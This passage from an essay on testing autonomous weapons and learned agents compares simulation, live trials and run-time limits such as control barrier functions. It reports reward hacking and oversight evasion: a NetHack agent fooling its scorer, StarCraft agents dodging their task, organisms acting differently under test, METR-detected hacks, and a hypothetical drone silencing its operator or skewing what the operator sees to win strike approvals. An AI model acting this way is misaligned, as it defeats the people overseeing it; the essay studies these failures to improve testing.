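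Lehman and colleagues' 32 accounts are an incomplete record. They chose them from 90 submissions to an open call, and they explain that most surprises are never published because researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. It mostly leaves out staged tests for bad behavior and focuses on surprises that arose in research on something else, so it cannot show whether planned tests find more misbehavior than researchers find by accident.

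Most of the people who found these strategies were looking for something else. OpenAI had put the boat race into an internal benchmark of racing skill, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition would lead agents to use tools. But a planned attack exposed KataGo's weakness, and Leike and colleagues built their grid worlds around failures they had foreseen. METR falls in between, because it was measuring what models could do but also searched systematically for cheating to find out how common it was.

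Researchers often made the accidental discoveries after noticing a strange score. Feldt became suspicious because the landings were too good. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that was credited with reaching a character called the Oracle in 40 percent of its attempts, although earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers looked at the runs, they saw that the agent stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations. This made nearby monsters keep changing their appearance, and when one looked like the Oracle, the scoring program counted the task as complete.

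A score can also look normal while an agent misbehaves. In another case that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose steadily, as they would if the agents were learning to fight. The researchers discovered only by watching the battles that the agents were running out of the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. Without someone watching, this case would have gone unreported, and so would a drone that occasionally destroyed the tower while its score stayed within the expected range.

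The claim that most such strategies first appeared in simulation has a similar weakness. Developers give learning agents most of their practice in simulators and games, so they would find most of these strategies there even if simulation were a poor way to detect them. Comparing simulation with live trials would require the number of discoveries per trial or per dollar in each, and neither collection includes those figures.

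Experiments on real hardware are much rarer, but they have also produced surprises. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an electronic circuit that would generate a steady signal. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the circuit that scored best was a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. A simulated circuit could not have done this unless the simulation included the nearby computers.

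A more recent case involved a learned controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. It kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers not to use the strategy again. A simulator would have shown which coils the controller was using, but it could have revealed the danger only if its builders had modeled the strain.

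### What planned search can add

Defenders of simulation can reply that a planned search can raise the detection rate by using trials where they are most likely to reveal a failure. KataGo's training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor without removing a weakness that an adversary then found with a fraction of that computing. The NetHack case also supports this reply. Earlier training methods had not found the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly.

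This reply gives people less reason to rely on older clean results. If a stronger search finds misbehavior that a weaker one missed, the earlier result was clean partly because the search was weak. A drone that passed last year's tests may need new ones when better search methods become available, even if nobody has changed the drone. More trials also help only if the agent behaves in them as it would in use, and Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that behaved differently when tested.

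Testers could estimate the detection rate by planting loopholes and counting how many their search finds. The environments used for SimHack already contain planted loopholes, though for a different purpose. The estimate might be too high, because a loophole that someone thought to plant may be easier to find than one that nobody has imagined.

Another approach is to compare two independent methods of detection. METR did this with runs of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the runs and flag suspicious ones. Both methods found the same two hacks. The score check also found one that the language model missed, and the language model found two that the score check missed. The language model therefore caught two of the score check's three hacks, which suggests a detection rate of about two-thirds. Since it found four in all,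 the true total would be about six, one more than the five METR knew of.

Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and METR warns that its counts may be much too low. The calculation also assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently, but both would probably miss a hack that earned an ordinary score and looked like honest work.

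## The case for live operational testing

Advocates of live operational testing point out that testers cannot find a failure that depends on something the simulator lacks, however thoroughly they search it. Builders model what they know about and consider important, so in this view the worst surprises come from what they don't know or never thought to include. A live test includes the real cables, weather and tired crews whether or not anyone has thought of them. If Hamilton's drone flew on a real range, its orders would travel through real radio equipment, even if nobody had remembered to model the tower.

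Advocates also care about who runs the test, because developers tend to test a system under the conditions they designed it for. Independent testers working with ordinary users have less reason to limit themselves to those conditions. Much of the support for this view comes from weapons that looked sound in early tests and then failed when real crews used them.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's main submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Navy meant it to run under a ship's keel, where a magnetic exploder would set off the warhead. A firing pin served as a backup if the torpedo struck the hull. WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* puts the price of one torpedo at more than $10,000 in 1931, when a new car cost $700, and lists the lack of realistic tests among the causes of the torpedo's wartime failures.

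The Mark 14 torpedo received little official testing before production, and that testing used a light dummy torpedo, according to Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020). The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* explains that the inert test warheads let the torpedo float after its run, which was bound to mislead the testers about its depth. With a real warhead, the torpedo was heavier and ran deeper.

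Submarine crews soon reported torpedoes passing under ships without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, arranged a test at Albany, Australia. The submarine Skipjack fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it cut a hole in a net at 25 feet. Several more shots gave similar results. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, the bureau rejected the results because of how Lockwood's crews had trimmed the torpedoes. It admitted the fault later that year.

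The torpedo still did not work after its depth was corrected. The magnetic exploder had worked in North American waters but failed in the Pacific, where the Earth's magnetic field is different, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. When crews relied on the firing pin instead, it often jammed or bent on impact. Lighter parts solved that problem in October 1943, almost two years into the war. The faults had hidden one another, because a torpedo that runs 15 feet too deep rarely hits a hull, so its firing pin is rarely tested.

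The dummy torpedo served as a model of the real Mark 14, but it was too light. A few shots with a full-weight warhead would have revealed the depth error before the war, but a calculation with the correct weight might have as well. The Mark 14 is therefore strong evidence against unrealistic tests, but weaker evidence that live tests are necessary.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an air-defense vehicle with two 40-millimeter guns and a radar on a tank chassis. The US Army wanted it to protect armored units from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. To save time, the developers used existing parts where they could, including a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's. In 1980, two companies' prototypes competed by shooting at target drones. The Army ordered production of the winner in 1982, before operational testers had tried it with ordinary units in realistic battles.

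In those battles, held in California in 1985, crews used the guns to defend armored forces against pilots who flew realistic attacks and hid behind terrain. Nobody could fire live ammunition at piloted aircraft, so instruments and computers determined which shots would have hit. Testers also fired the guns at unmanned targets in New Mexico. The radar had trouble picking out slow or hovering helicopters among trees and hills, a much smaller problem for a fighter looking for other aircraft in open sky. Newer Soviet helicopters could also launch missiles from beyond the guns' range of about four kilometers.

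Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program in August 1985, after it had cost about $1.8 billion. He concluded that the gun offered too little improvement to justify spending more. The individual parts had worked elsewhere and the prototypes could hit targets, but this did not show whether crews could protect a moving unit from pilots who were trying to beat them. The operational test showed this, although it relied on a model to decide who had been hit.

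### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies the objects on its radar and can carry out much of an engagement automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

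A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew also lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had little outside information to correct the mistake. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that Patriot units had too little information about the wider air battle, and that the system operated largely automatically and crews had trained to trust it. Such automation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time for human judgment, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

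Intercept tests on a range show whether Patriot can hit a target, but they give it few chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. Reproducing the air traffic of a war would be extremely expensive. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot units millions of opportunities to misidentify one. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. If each sortie carried the same risk, a test with 500 friendly sorties would have had about a 2 percent chance of producing a loss.

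This case therefore supports live testing less than it first appears to, because the failure emerged in real use and a live test of normal size would probably have missed it. But training exercises had already revealed one of the causes. The board reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many of them, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A live test can reveal causes of a rare accident even when it is too short to produce the accident, but this helps only if someone acts on the findings.

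### The drone boats of 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of a California harbor for a test. The drone boat's engine was in neutral and its autonomy software was off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the lock on the software, which then somehow switched on. The software had a rule to keep the drone boat 80 meters from all other objects, but the drone boat was still tied to the support boat. It sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the support boat and capsized it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

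The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the drone, fell into the water. The drone then turned back and approached at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain out. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

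In another test a few weeks later, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

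Earlier results had been encouraging. In April the Navy unit buying the boats had called a successful demonstration of their control software "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy". L3Harris (2022), the company whose software controlled the towed boat, had also reported that a larger ship navigated autonomously for more than 120 hours in compliance with international collision rules. That ship used software called ASView, and no public account establishes that the towed boat did too.

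A boat being towed cannot obey a rule to stay 80 meters from everything, though the rule is sensible in open water. A simulator could have shown this if someone had modeled the tow rope and switched on the autonomy software during towing, but the procedure called for the software to be off, so the builders had little reason to test that case. Once people knew of the problem, they added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode clearly.

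The accident also shows the danger of learning this way, since the captain could have died. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, but a spokesperson described such tests as part of an iterative approach. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a boat made by Saronic, one of the two companies whose boats collided, succeeded in real use. Failures in early live tests don't prove that a technology will fail in service.

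### How far the cases apply to learned agents

None of the four cases is known to have involved a learned agent. The Mark 14 was a mechanical device, and Patriot and the Sergeant York followed rules that engineers had written. The towed drone boat followed a fixed distance rule, and public accounts of the two boat accidents do not describe a trained policy.

A learned agent can also encounter conditions that its simulator lacked, such as a tow rope. Investigators traced the towing accident to one command and one rule, but they might find no comparable rule to correct in a learned policy.

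Live tests are less likely to reveal rare misbehavior. The Engines of Our Ingenuity cites estimates that the Mark 14 failed 50 to 80 percent of the time. If a weapon fails half the time, five shots have a 97 percent chance of including at least one failure. But if Hamilton's drone would destroy the communication tower in one mission out of a thousand, thirty live missions would have only a 3 percent chance of revealing the problem. Testers would need about 3,000 missions for a 95 percent chance.

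The sample is also skewed, like the collections of surprises from simulators. People are less likely to write about a program in which live tests only confirmed the simulation, so these cases cannot show how often live testing finds something that a good simulation would have missed.

### When the real threat is not on the range

The F-35 stealth fighter is the best counterexample to the claim that live testing should be the deciding evidence. Its pilots must survive against dense, modern air defenses and enemy fighters, which US test ranges could not reproduce in sufficient numbers or with enough realism. An adversary might also learn from watching the aircraft use its most sensitive capabilities in the open air. Testers therefore planned to fly 64 trials in a simulator and count the results in the official evaluation.

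The simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Patuxent River, Maryland. Pilots sit in realistic cockpits and fly missions together against simulated aircraft, missiles and radars. The simulator runs the F-35's own mission software, so testers can observe how the software and the pilots respond to simulated threats.

Building the F-35 simulator took much longer than planned. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, had been developing a different simulator, but the program office abandoned that effort in 2015 and turned to a government team. Formal operational testing started in December 2018, and the Pentagon had expected to decide on full-rate production about a year later. Pilots finished most of the flights over real ranges before the simulator was ready. As the schedule kept slipping, the Pentagon brought in outside engineering organizations to review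 the remaining work.

Much of that work went into validating the models of the aircraft, its sensors and its weapons, first separately and then together, so that the test agencies could accredit the simulator. Pilots completed the 64 trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than planned. By then Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly a thousand aircraft, so the trials came too late to affect how those aircraft were built.

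The F-35 shows that a simulator can be worth including in an operational test. Without one, testers would have had no direct evidence about the missions that mattered most. The public record does not show whether the simulator found serious problems that the flights had missed, because detailed results on combat effectiveness are classified.

Advocates of live testing can point out that the F-35 simulator's credibility rested on live flights. Those flights could validate its model of the aircraft much better than its models of enemy weapons, because US testers rarely have the real weapons to fly against and must rely on intelligence. The pilots had also learned to fly outside the simulator, whereas an agent trained in it may learn to exploit its errors.

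The test office wants more simulation of this kind. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more aircraft, radars and weapons in the Joint Simulation Environment, so it can represent the first night of a war against a major power. It also recommends a simulated range for autonomous systems, where testers could connect real hardware and software to a model of the battlefield. But it warns that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the US can build validated models of them. Recent tests of shipboard electronic warfare systems, for example, had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

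### Limits of the live range

The same document lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live testing. Modern weapons can fly farther than the available airspace allows, and the Navy lacks a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who was then performing the duties of the office's director, wrote that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Quade added that simulation must be continuously validated to fill the gap.

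Safety rules can make misbehavior harder to find in live tests. No responsible tester would let Hamilton's drone fly with live weapons near its operator. The drone would carry dummy weapons, and a computer would decide whether a simulated shot had destroyed the tower. If it had, the computer would also have to cut off the operator's orders, because the real tower would still be standing. Testers could therefore leave out the opportunity for the attack even on a live range.

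A safety pilot or remote shutdown could also end the flight before the testers saw what the drone would do next. These safeguards are worth having, but they leave some of the most dangerous behavior to be tested in simulation. Live tests are better suited to checking what a simulation is likely to get wrong, such as radio links and how crews actually give orders.

### The independent test office

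Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favor. Its director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. In a letter released in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross traced DOT&E's founding to scandals over poor testing (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, whose early test failures were already known.

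Its independence matters because the people who conduct operational tests belong to the military services. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, argued in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that service leaders have reasons to want weapons fielded quickly and without scrutiny. The Bureau of Ordnance had shown the danger of this conflict of interest decades earlier, when it judged complaints about its own torpedo.

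In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, lists 89 authorized civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorized posts, of which 106 were filled, and the same low of 30.

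The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Part of this drop does not reflect weaker scrutiny, because some programs had ended or merged with others. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee the rest.

Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Quade's annual report also argued for bringing developers and testers together earlier to find faults when they are cheaper to fix. But Senator Elizabeth Warren and Norcross objected that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. An earlier letter from Warren's office cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile-defense system.

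GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields where they lacked expertise. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a flaw because of the cuts.

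The public has also lost easy access to the office's findings. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026), which found the files themselves still online on 17 August. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the official collection. The department says adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports into profiles of US weaknesses. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future annual reports would be public.

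The security concern is plausible because AI is good at combining scattered facts. Critics reply that the law requires an unclassified version without access restrictions, and that Congress and the public use the reports to judge whether weapons work. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost much of their value because they had become less candid. Removing the reports makes it harder for people who study simulation to compare programs' predictions with the results of operational tests.

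Programs can also avoid some of this scrutiny by using the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's route for developing and fielding systems quickly. Warren and Norcross noted that by February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in this tier. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department's January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The board cannot waive the legal requirement for live data in operational tests, but the manuals on validating simulators are department policy, so it could in principle waive their rules for a learned agent.

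## The case that no amount of testing is enough

Testers may fly the drone for months, in simulation or on a live range, without seeing it misbehave. People who think no amount of testing is enough point out that this record proves little if the failure they fear is rare. Their argument is mostly arithmetic, and engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants made it decades before anyone used a learned agent to fly an aircraft.

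### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone attacks the communication tower in a fraction p of its missions. The chance that it behaves in one mission is 1 − p. If the missions are independent, the chance that it behaves in n missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a drone with a failure rate of p would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

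(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a thousand missions takes 2,995 missions without a failure, and supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes just under 3 million. A squadron that flew ten test missions a day would need about ten months for the first claim and about 820 years for the second. These are minimums, because if the drone failed once during the test, the squadron would need about 4,700 missions instead of 2,995 to support the first claim.

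Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep working. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. By the same formula, a drone that has flown 3,000 missions without failure has a 75 percent chance of getting through the next 1,000.

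An observer with good reasons to trust the design can expect a longer time to failure than the test alone supports. But if the required time to failure is a thousand times longer than the test, nearly all of the confidence has to come from those reasons.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applied this kind of reasoning to software that controls aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. It considered a requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. The calculation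 assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If the risk changes during a flight, testers need even more time.

A requirement this strict is defensible for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also note that military systems often have looser safety requirements, because designers trade safety against performance in combat. The argument is much weaker for a drone that is allowed to fail once in a thousand missions than for an airliner.

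Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. When they did this with data from a real program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 bugs, but the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, which testers could check in 16 days at a tenth of a second per input. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way would save little time.

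In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock did the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars. They used the 2013 safety record of American drivers as the benchmark and imagined 100 self-driving cars running around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Human drivers' record | To show a rate no worse than this, if no failures occur | To measure the rate to within 20 percent | To show a rate 20 percent better than this |
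|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 11 billion miles, 500 years |
| Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles, 2 months | 125 million miles, 5.7 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |
| Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million miles, 1 month | 51 million miles, 2.3 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

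All the figures use 95 percent confidence, and those in the last column also give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes their figures optimistic. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Their results also show that a fleet could learn a good deal about ordinary crashes from a few months or years of testing.

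In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones objected that 100 cars was an arbitrary number. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before anyone allows mass use. Driving a large fleet on public roads can show afterwards whether the cars were safe, but other people bear the risk in the meantime.

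### Why simulated missions do not fill the gap

A simulator can run the required number of tests. The simulated military commander described earlier fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours, and at that rate 3 million battles would take 26 days. But the formula applies to simulated missions only if they resemble real ones in every way that affects the failure.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits the trigger of a failure that would send the drone out of its assigned area in one of every hundred real missions. Clean simulated runs do nothing to lower that 1 percent, because a simulator without the trigger would produce clean runs too. The total risk is

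(chance the simulator is adequate × failure rate if it is) + (chance it omits the trigger × failure rate if it does).

Three million clean runs might support a failure rate of one in a million if the simulator is adequate. But suppose there is a 1% chance that it is inadequate, and a 1% failure rate in that case. That adds one in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, a hundred times more than the first figure. Even three billion clean runs would leave the total almost unchanged. Some methods estimate rare failure rates with far fewer runs, but they too can only find triggers that the simulator contains.

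*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to airliners. If 90 percent of newly certified models had at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent had one in a hundred flights, a passenger on a new model would face an accident risk of about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk would come from the chance that the certification was wrong.

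Strigini adds that safe operation under close monitoring can reduce this doubt. In the drone example, after 300 clean live missions, the chance that the simulator omits the trigger would fall from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, and the risk from the omission from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. A few hundred live flights can therefore reduce the doubt when billions of simulated ones cannot, provided the omitted failure is fairly common. If it occurred only once in 10,000 real missions, the same flights would barely change the estimate.

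The formula also requires test missions to have the same mix of conditions as real ones. The space-filling designs that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends deliberately don't match that mix, so rare conditions are heavily overrepresented. Testers who want a failure rate must either weight the results by how often each condition occurs in real missions, which they may not know, or run a separate set of missions.

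### Why retraining resets the count

A clean record is evidence about the policy that produced it. Suppose the drone completes 2,900 clean missions, its developers retrain it to fly better in rain, and the new policy completes another 100. If testers count only the missions flown by the new policy, they can claim a failure rate below about 3 percent. A squadron that flew ten missions a day and received a new policy every month would never have more than about 300 clean missions with any one policy, so it could never claim a rate much below 1 percent.

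Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be than the old one. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists software updates and continual changes in the environment among the threats to any claim based on miles driven.

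Engineers who change ordinary software can see which lines changed and argue that the rest still works as before. That argument is much harder to make for a learned agent, because retraining can change weights throughout the network. Still, restarting the count of test experience from zero is too strict if the new policy mostly acts like the old one. Strigini and colleagues have worked on giving partial credit for experience gained before a change, but Strigini reports that strong claims remain hard to prove.

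### Limits enforced during use

People convinced by this argument favor run-time limits, which check each command as it arrives, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. Fighter aircraft already carry a simple version that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground.

A control barrier function is a more gradual method. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses one to keep simulated aircraft away from each other and behind a geofence, an invisible boundary in the air.

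1. Engineers define a safe set, which contains every state they consider acceptable. They do this with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a geofence, h can be the distance to the fence.
2. They set a condition on how fast h may fall. In its simplest form the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.1 per second, a drone 1,000 meters from the fence may approach it at up to 100 meters per second. At 100 meters the limit is 10 meters per second, and at the fence it is zero, so the drone never crosses.
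3. At every moment, a computer looks for the command closest to the agent's own that meets the condition. If the agent's command already meets it, the command passes through unchanged. If the drone is 100 meters away and the agent orders 30 meters per second toward the fence and 40 along it, the computer cuts the 30 to 10 and leaves the 40 alone.

The example suits a small drone that can change its velocity almost at once. An airplane has to roll before it can turn, so its distance from the fence does not respond immediately to a command. Molnar and colleagues therefore built more elaborate functions that also account for the aircraft's motion. Their guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any correction, however sharp, so it would no longer hold if the commands were simply capped at what a real aircraft can do.

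### The 2024 flight tests

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, dealt with this problem by building the limits around a maneuver the aircraft is known to be able to fly. Their backup maneuver is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The computer keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and uses the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as h. It then mixes two commands:

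command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to zero when the margin is large and rises to one as the margin disappears. This takes less computation than searching for the smallest correction.

The team tested the system on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The limits were a geofence, an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, and a load on the pilot of 0.2 to 4 g. The computer enforced the load limit by capping the command. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot rolled hard toward the geofence for about 25 seconds, and the aircraft kept flying parallel to it.

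The system passed all 14 test points, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the team's model simplified how the aircraft's controls respond. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

AI agents have flown the X-62A in mock dogfights, but none flew it in these tests. The results are still relevant to learned agents, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who issues the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits tests them harder than normal flying does. But a training algorithm can try far more sequences of commands than a pilot can in five flights. An agent rewarded for tight turns might learn to use the extra fraction of a g on every turn.

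By the zero-failure formula, 14 trials without a failure support only the claim that the system fails less than about 19 percent of the time. Most of the confidence in the system therefore has to come from the mathematics, and Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantees depend on the aircraft model.

Two other studies put such limits on learned controllers, with mixed results. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), a learned component adjusts a conventional flight controller, and a safety filter can override the result. If the learned component has no information about the overrides, it treats their effects as errors to correct. Its adjustments then grow until they reach a preset bound, which can make the aircraft less stable. Accounting for the overrides in its learning signal prevents this.

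*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. A barrier function that used a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions to correct the policy's commands did not measurably improve safety. Correcting the policy's observations with the same estimate cut near-collisions by 90 percent. The policy had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and the barrier function disrupted this by evaluating one step at a time. This result favors informing an agent over overriding it, but only when the agent has learned to do the right thing, because better information would also help a drone that had learned to attack the tower.

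### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Run-time limits protect only against dangers that someone has specified and the aircraft can sense. During some of the X-62A tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. It can be hard to say in advance which states are safe in flight testing, because the aircraft's behavior is partly unknown. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to build a monitor that warns the pilot of danger ahead, but the monitor again depends on a simulator.

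Strategies that agents learn from reward often break no physical limit. The StarCraft II agents that ran away so that the built-in program would fight for them followed the game's rules. Hamilton's drone could destroy the communication tower while obeying every limit on altitude, load and position. Engineers would have to think of the attack before they could add a no-strike zone around the tower.

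A better constraint would be a lock that requires the operator's approval before each strike, since the engineers would not need to list every way of silencing the operator. But an agent rewarded for destroying sites would still gain from getting more approvals. If it also controlled what the operator saw, it could learn to show doubtful targets from their most convincing angle, and the lock would accept those approvals as valid.

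A limit can also do harm if the system cannot obey it. The towed drone boat, for example, had to keep its distance from the boat it was tied to. A safe set is useful only if the vehicle can enter it and stay there, so Singletary and colleagues start from a maneuver that keeps the aircraft safe.

### What limits leave for testing to prove

Defenders of run-time limits reply that the limits can be worthwhile without preventing every kind of misbehavior. If the limits reliably rule out the worst physical outcomes, testers have less to prove about the agent.

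Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much less. Their model was the shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which combines two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One is a complex software system of about 100,000 lines, which nobody could plausibly claim was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

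Engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because a situation that defeats one is more likely than average to defeat the other. But the simple system may be perfect, in the sense that it will never fail in a way that matters. Whether it is perfect was settled when it was built and does not depend on which emergency arises. The chance that both fail is therefore at most

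(chance that the complex system fails) × (chance that the simple one is imperfect).

Suppose testing and other evidence put the chance that the drone tries to leave its assigned area at one in a thousand missions, and the geofence mechanism has a 1 percent chance of having any flaw. The drone would then get out in at most one mission in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 clean missions. Multiplying the one-in-10,000 risk from the incomplete simulator by the same 1 percent would reduce it to one in a million.

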